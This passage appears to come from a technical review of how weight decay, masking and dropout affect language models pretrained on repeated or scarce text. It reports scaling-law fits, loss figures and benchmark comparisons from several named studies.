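The law is also fitted to particular experiments, whereas a VC bound holds for every distribution with a stated probability. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the simplest version to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, which used a different architecture and text collection and up to 64 passes. P was 0.0029, about an eighth of its value in Lovelace and colleagues' own runs at λ = 0.1. In a version where the overfitting penalty can grow as a power of W/m, the power was 1.05 on their own data and 0.58 on the older runs. The ratio is useful for predicting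 overfitting, but its multiplier and exact form don't carry over from one training setup to another.

The cost of extra parameters also depends on keeping λ fixed. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned weight decay, learning rate and passes separately for 20 combinations of model size and text. They then fitted the tuned losses with

loss = E + (A/W^ρ + B/m^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

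In this formula, more parameters always lower the loss, but by less when text is scarce. When fitted to results from up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' results much better. So a high W/m limits how much extra parameters help, but it need not make the larger model worse if regularisation is tuned to each model.

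### Masking and dropout

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides. Several studies found that repeating the training text harms them less than it harms autoregressive models. In Ni and colleagues' 96-pass experiment, removing weight decay made the diffusion models' final performance only slightly worse.

Xu and colleagues showed that much of the diffusion models' advantage came from weak regularisation of the autoregressive models. They trained 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the autoregressive model 3.42. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss, so this small reversal does not prove that the autoregressive model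 was better.

Masking can improve results even when weight decay is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on each text twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses. This lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped at every model size and with every random seed they compared. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The method needs more computation per step, so it makes sense mainly when text is scarcer than computing power.

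Gao and colleagues compared several regularisers in their 120-pass experiment. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% with the default weight decay (λ = 0.1) and 50.0% with λ = 0.5. A diffusion model reached 48.1%. Keeping λ at 0.1 and adding 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers gave 51.3%. Several measures therefore work on repeated text, and weight decay was not the best of them in this comparison.

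### When the lowest validation loss is not the goal

Most of these studies judge a model by its loss on held-out text from the same source. Lower loss went with better performance in Kim and colleagues' work, where the best ensemble averaged about 9% higher across three benchmarks than the best model under the default recipe. But developers usually train a language model further before people use it, and the best weight decay for a model that will be trained further can differ from the one that gives the lowest held-out loss.

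Han and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 140 tokens per parameter, varying the weight decay coefficient λ. Validation loss was lowest at the default λ = 0.1 (2.609) and rose to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. But after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, the default model did worst of the three and the λ = 0.3 model did best.

Their results for single-pass training, at 20 tokens per parameter, conflict with those of Lovelace and colleagues. Validation loss was lowest with λ between 0.5 and 1.0, whereas Lovelace and colleagues found that any value above 0.1 raised the loss on fresh text at every computing budget. Different learning rates could explain this, since Lovelace and colleagues kept theirs at 0.0002 throughout. The evidence that strong decay helps is more consistent for repeated text than for fresh text.

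Weight decay does not always help, even on repeated text. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Several passes and an ensemble improved its accuracy, but weight decay did not. The experiments that trained models from scratch also used small models. Kim, Xu and their colleagues went up to 1.4 billion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of at most about 1 billion, although a few test runs reached 5 billion, and they caution that the fitted exponents may not hold for the much larger models that leading developers train.
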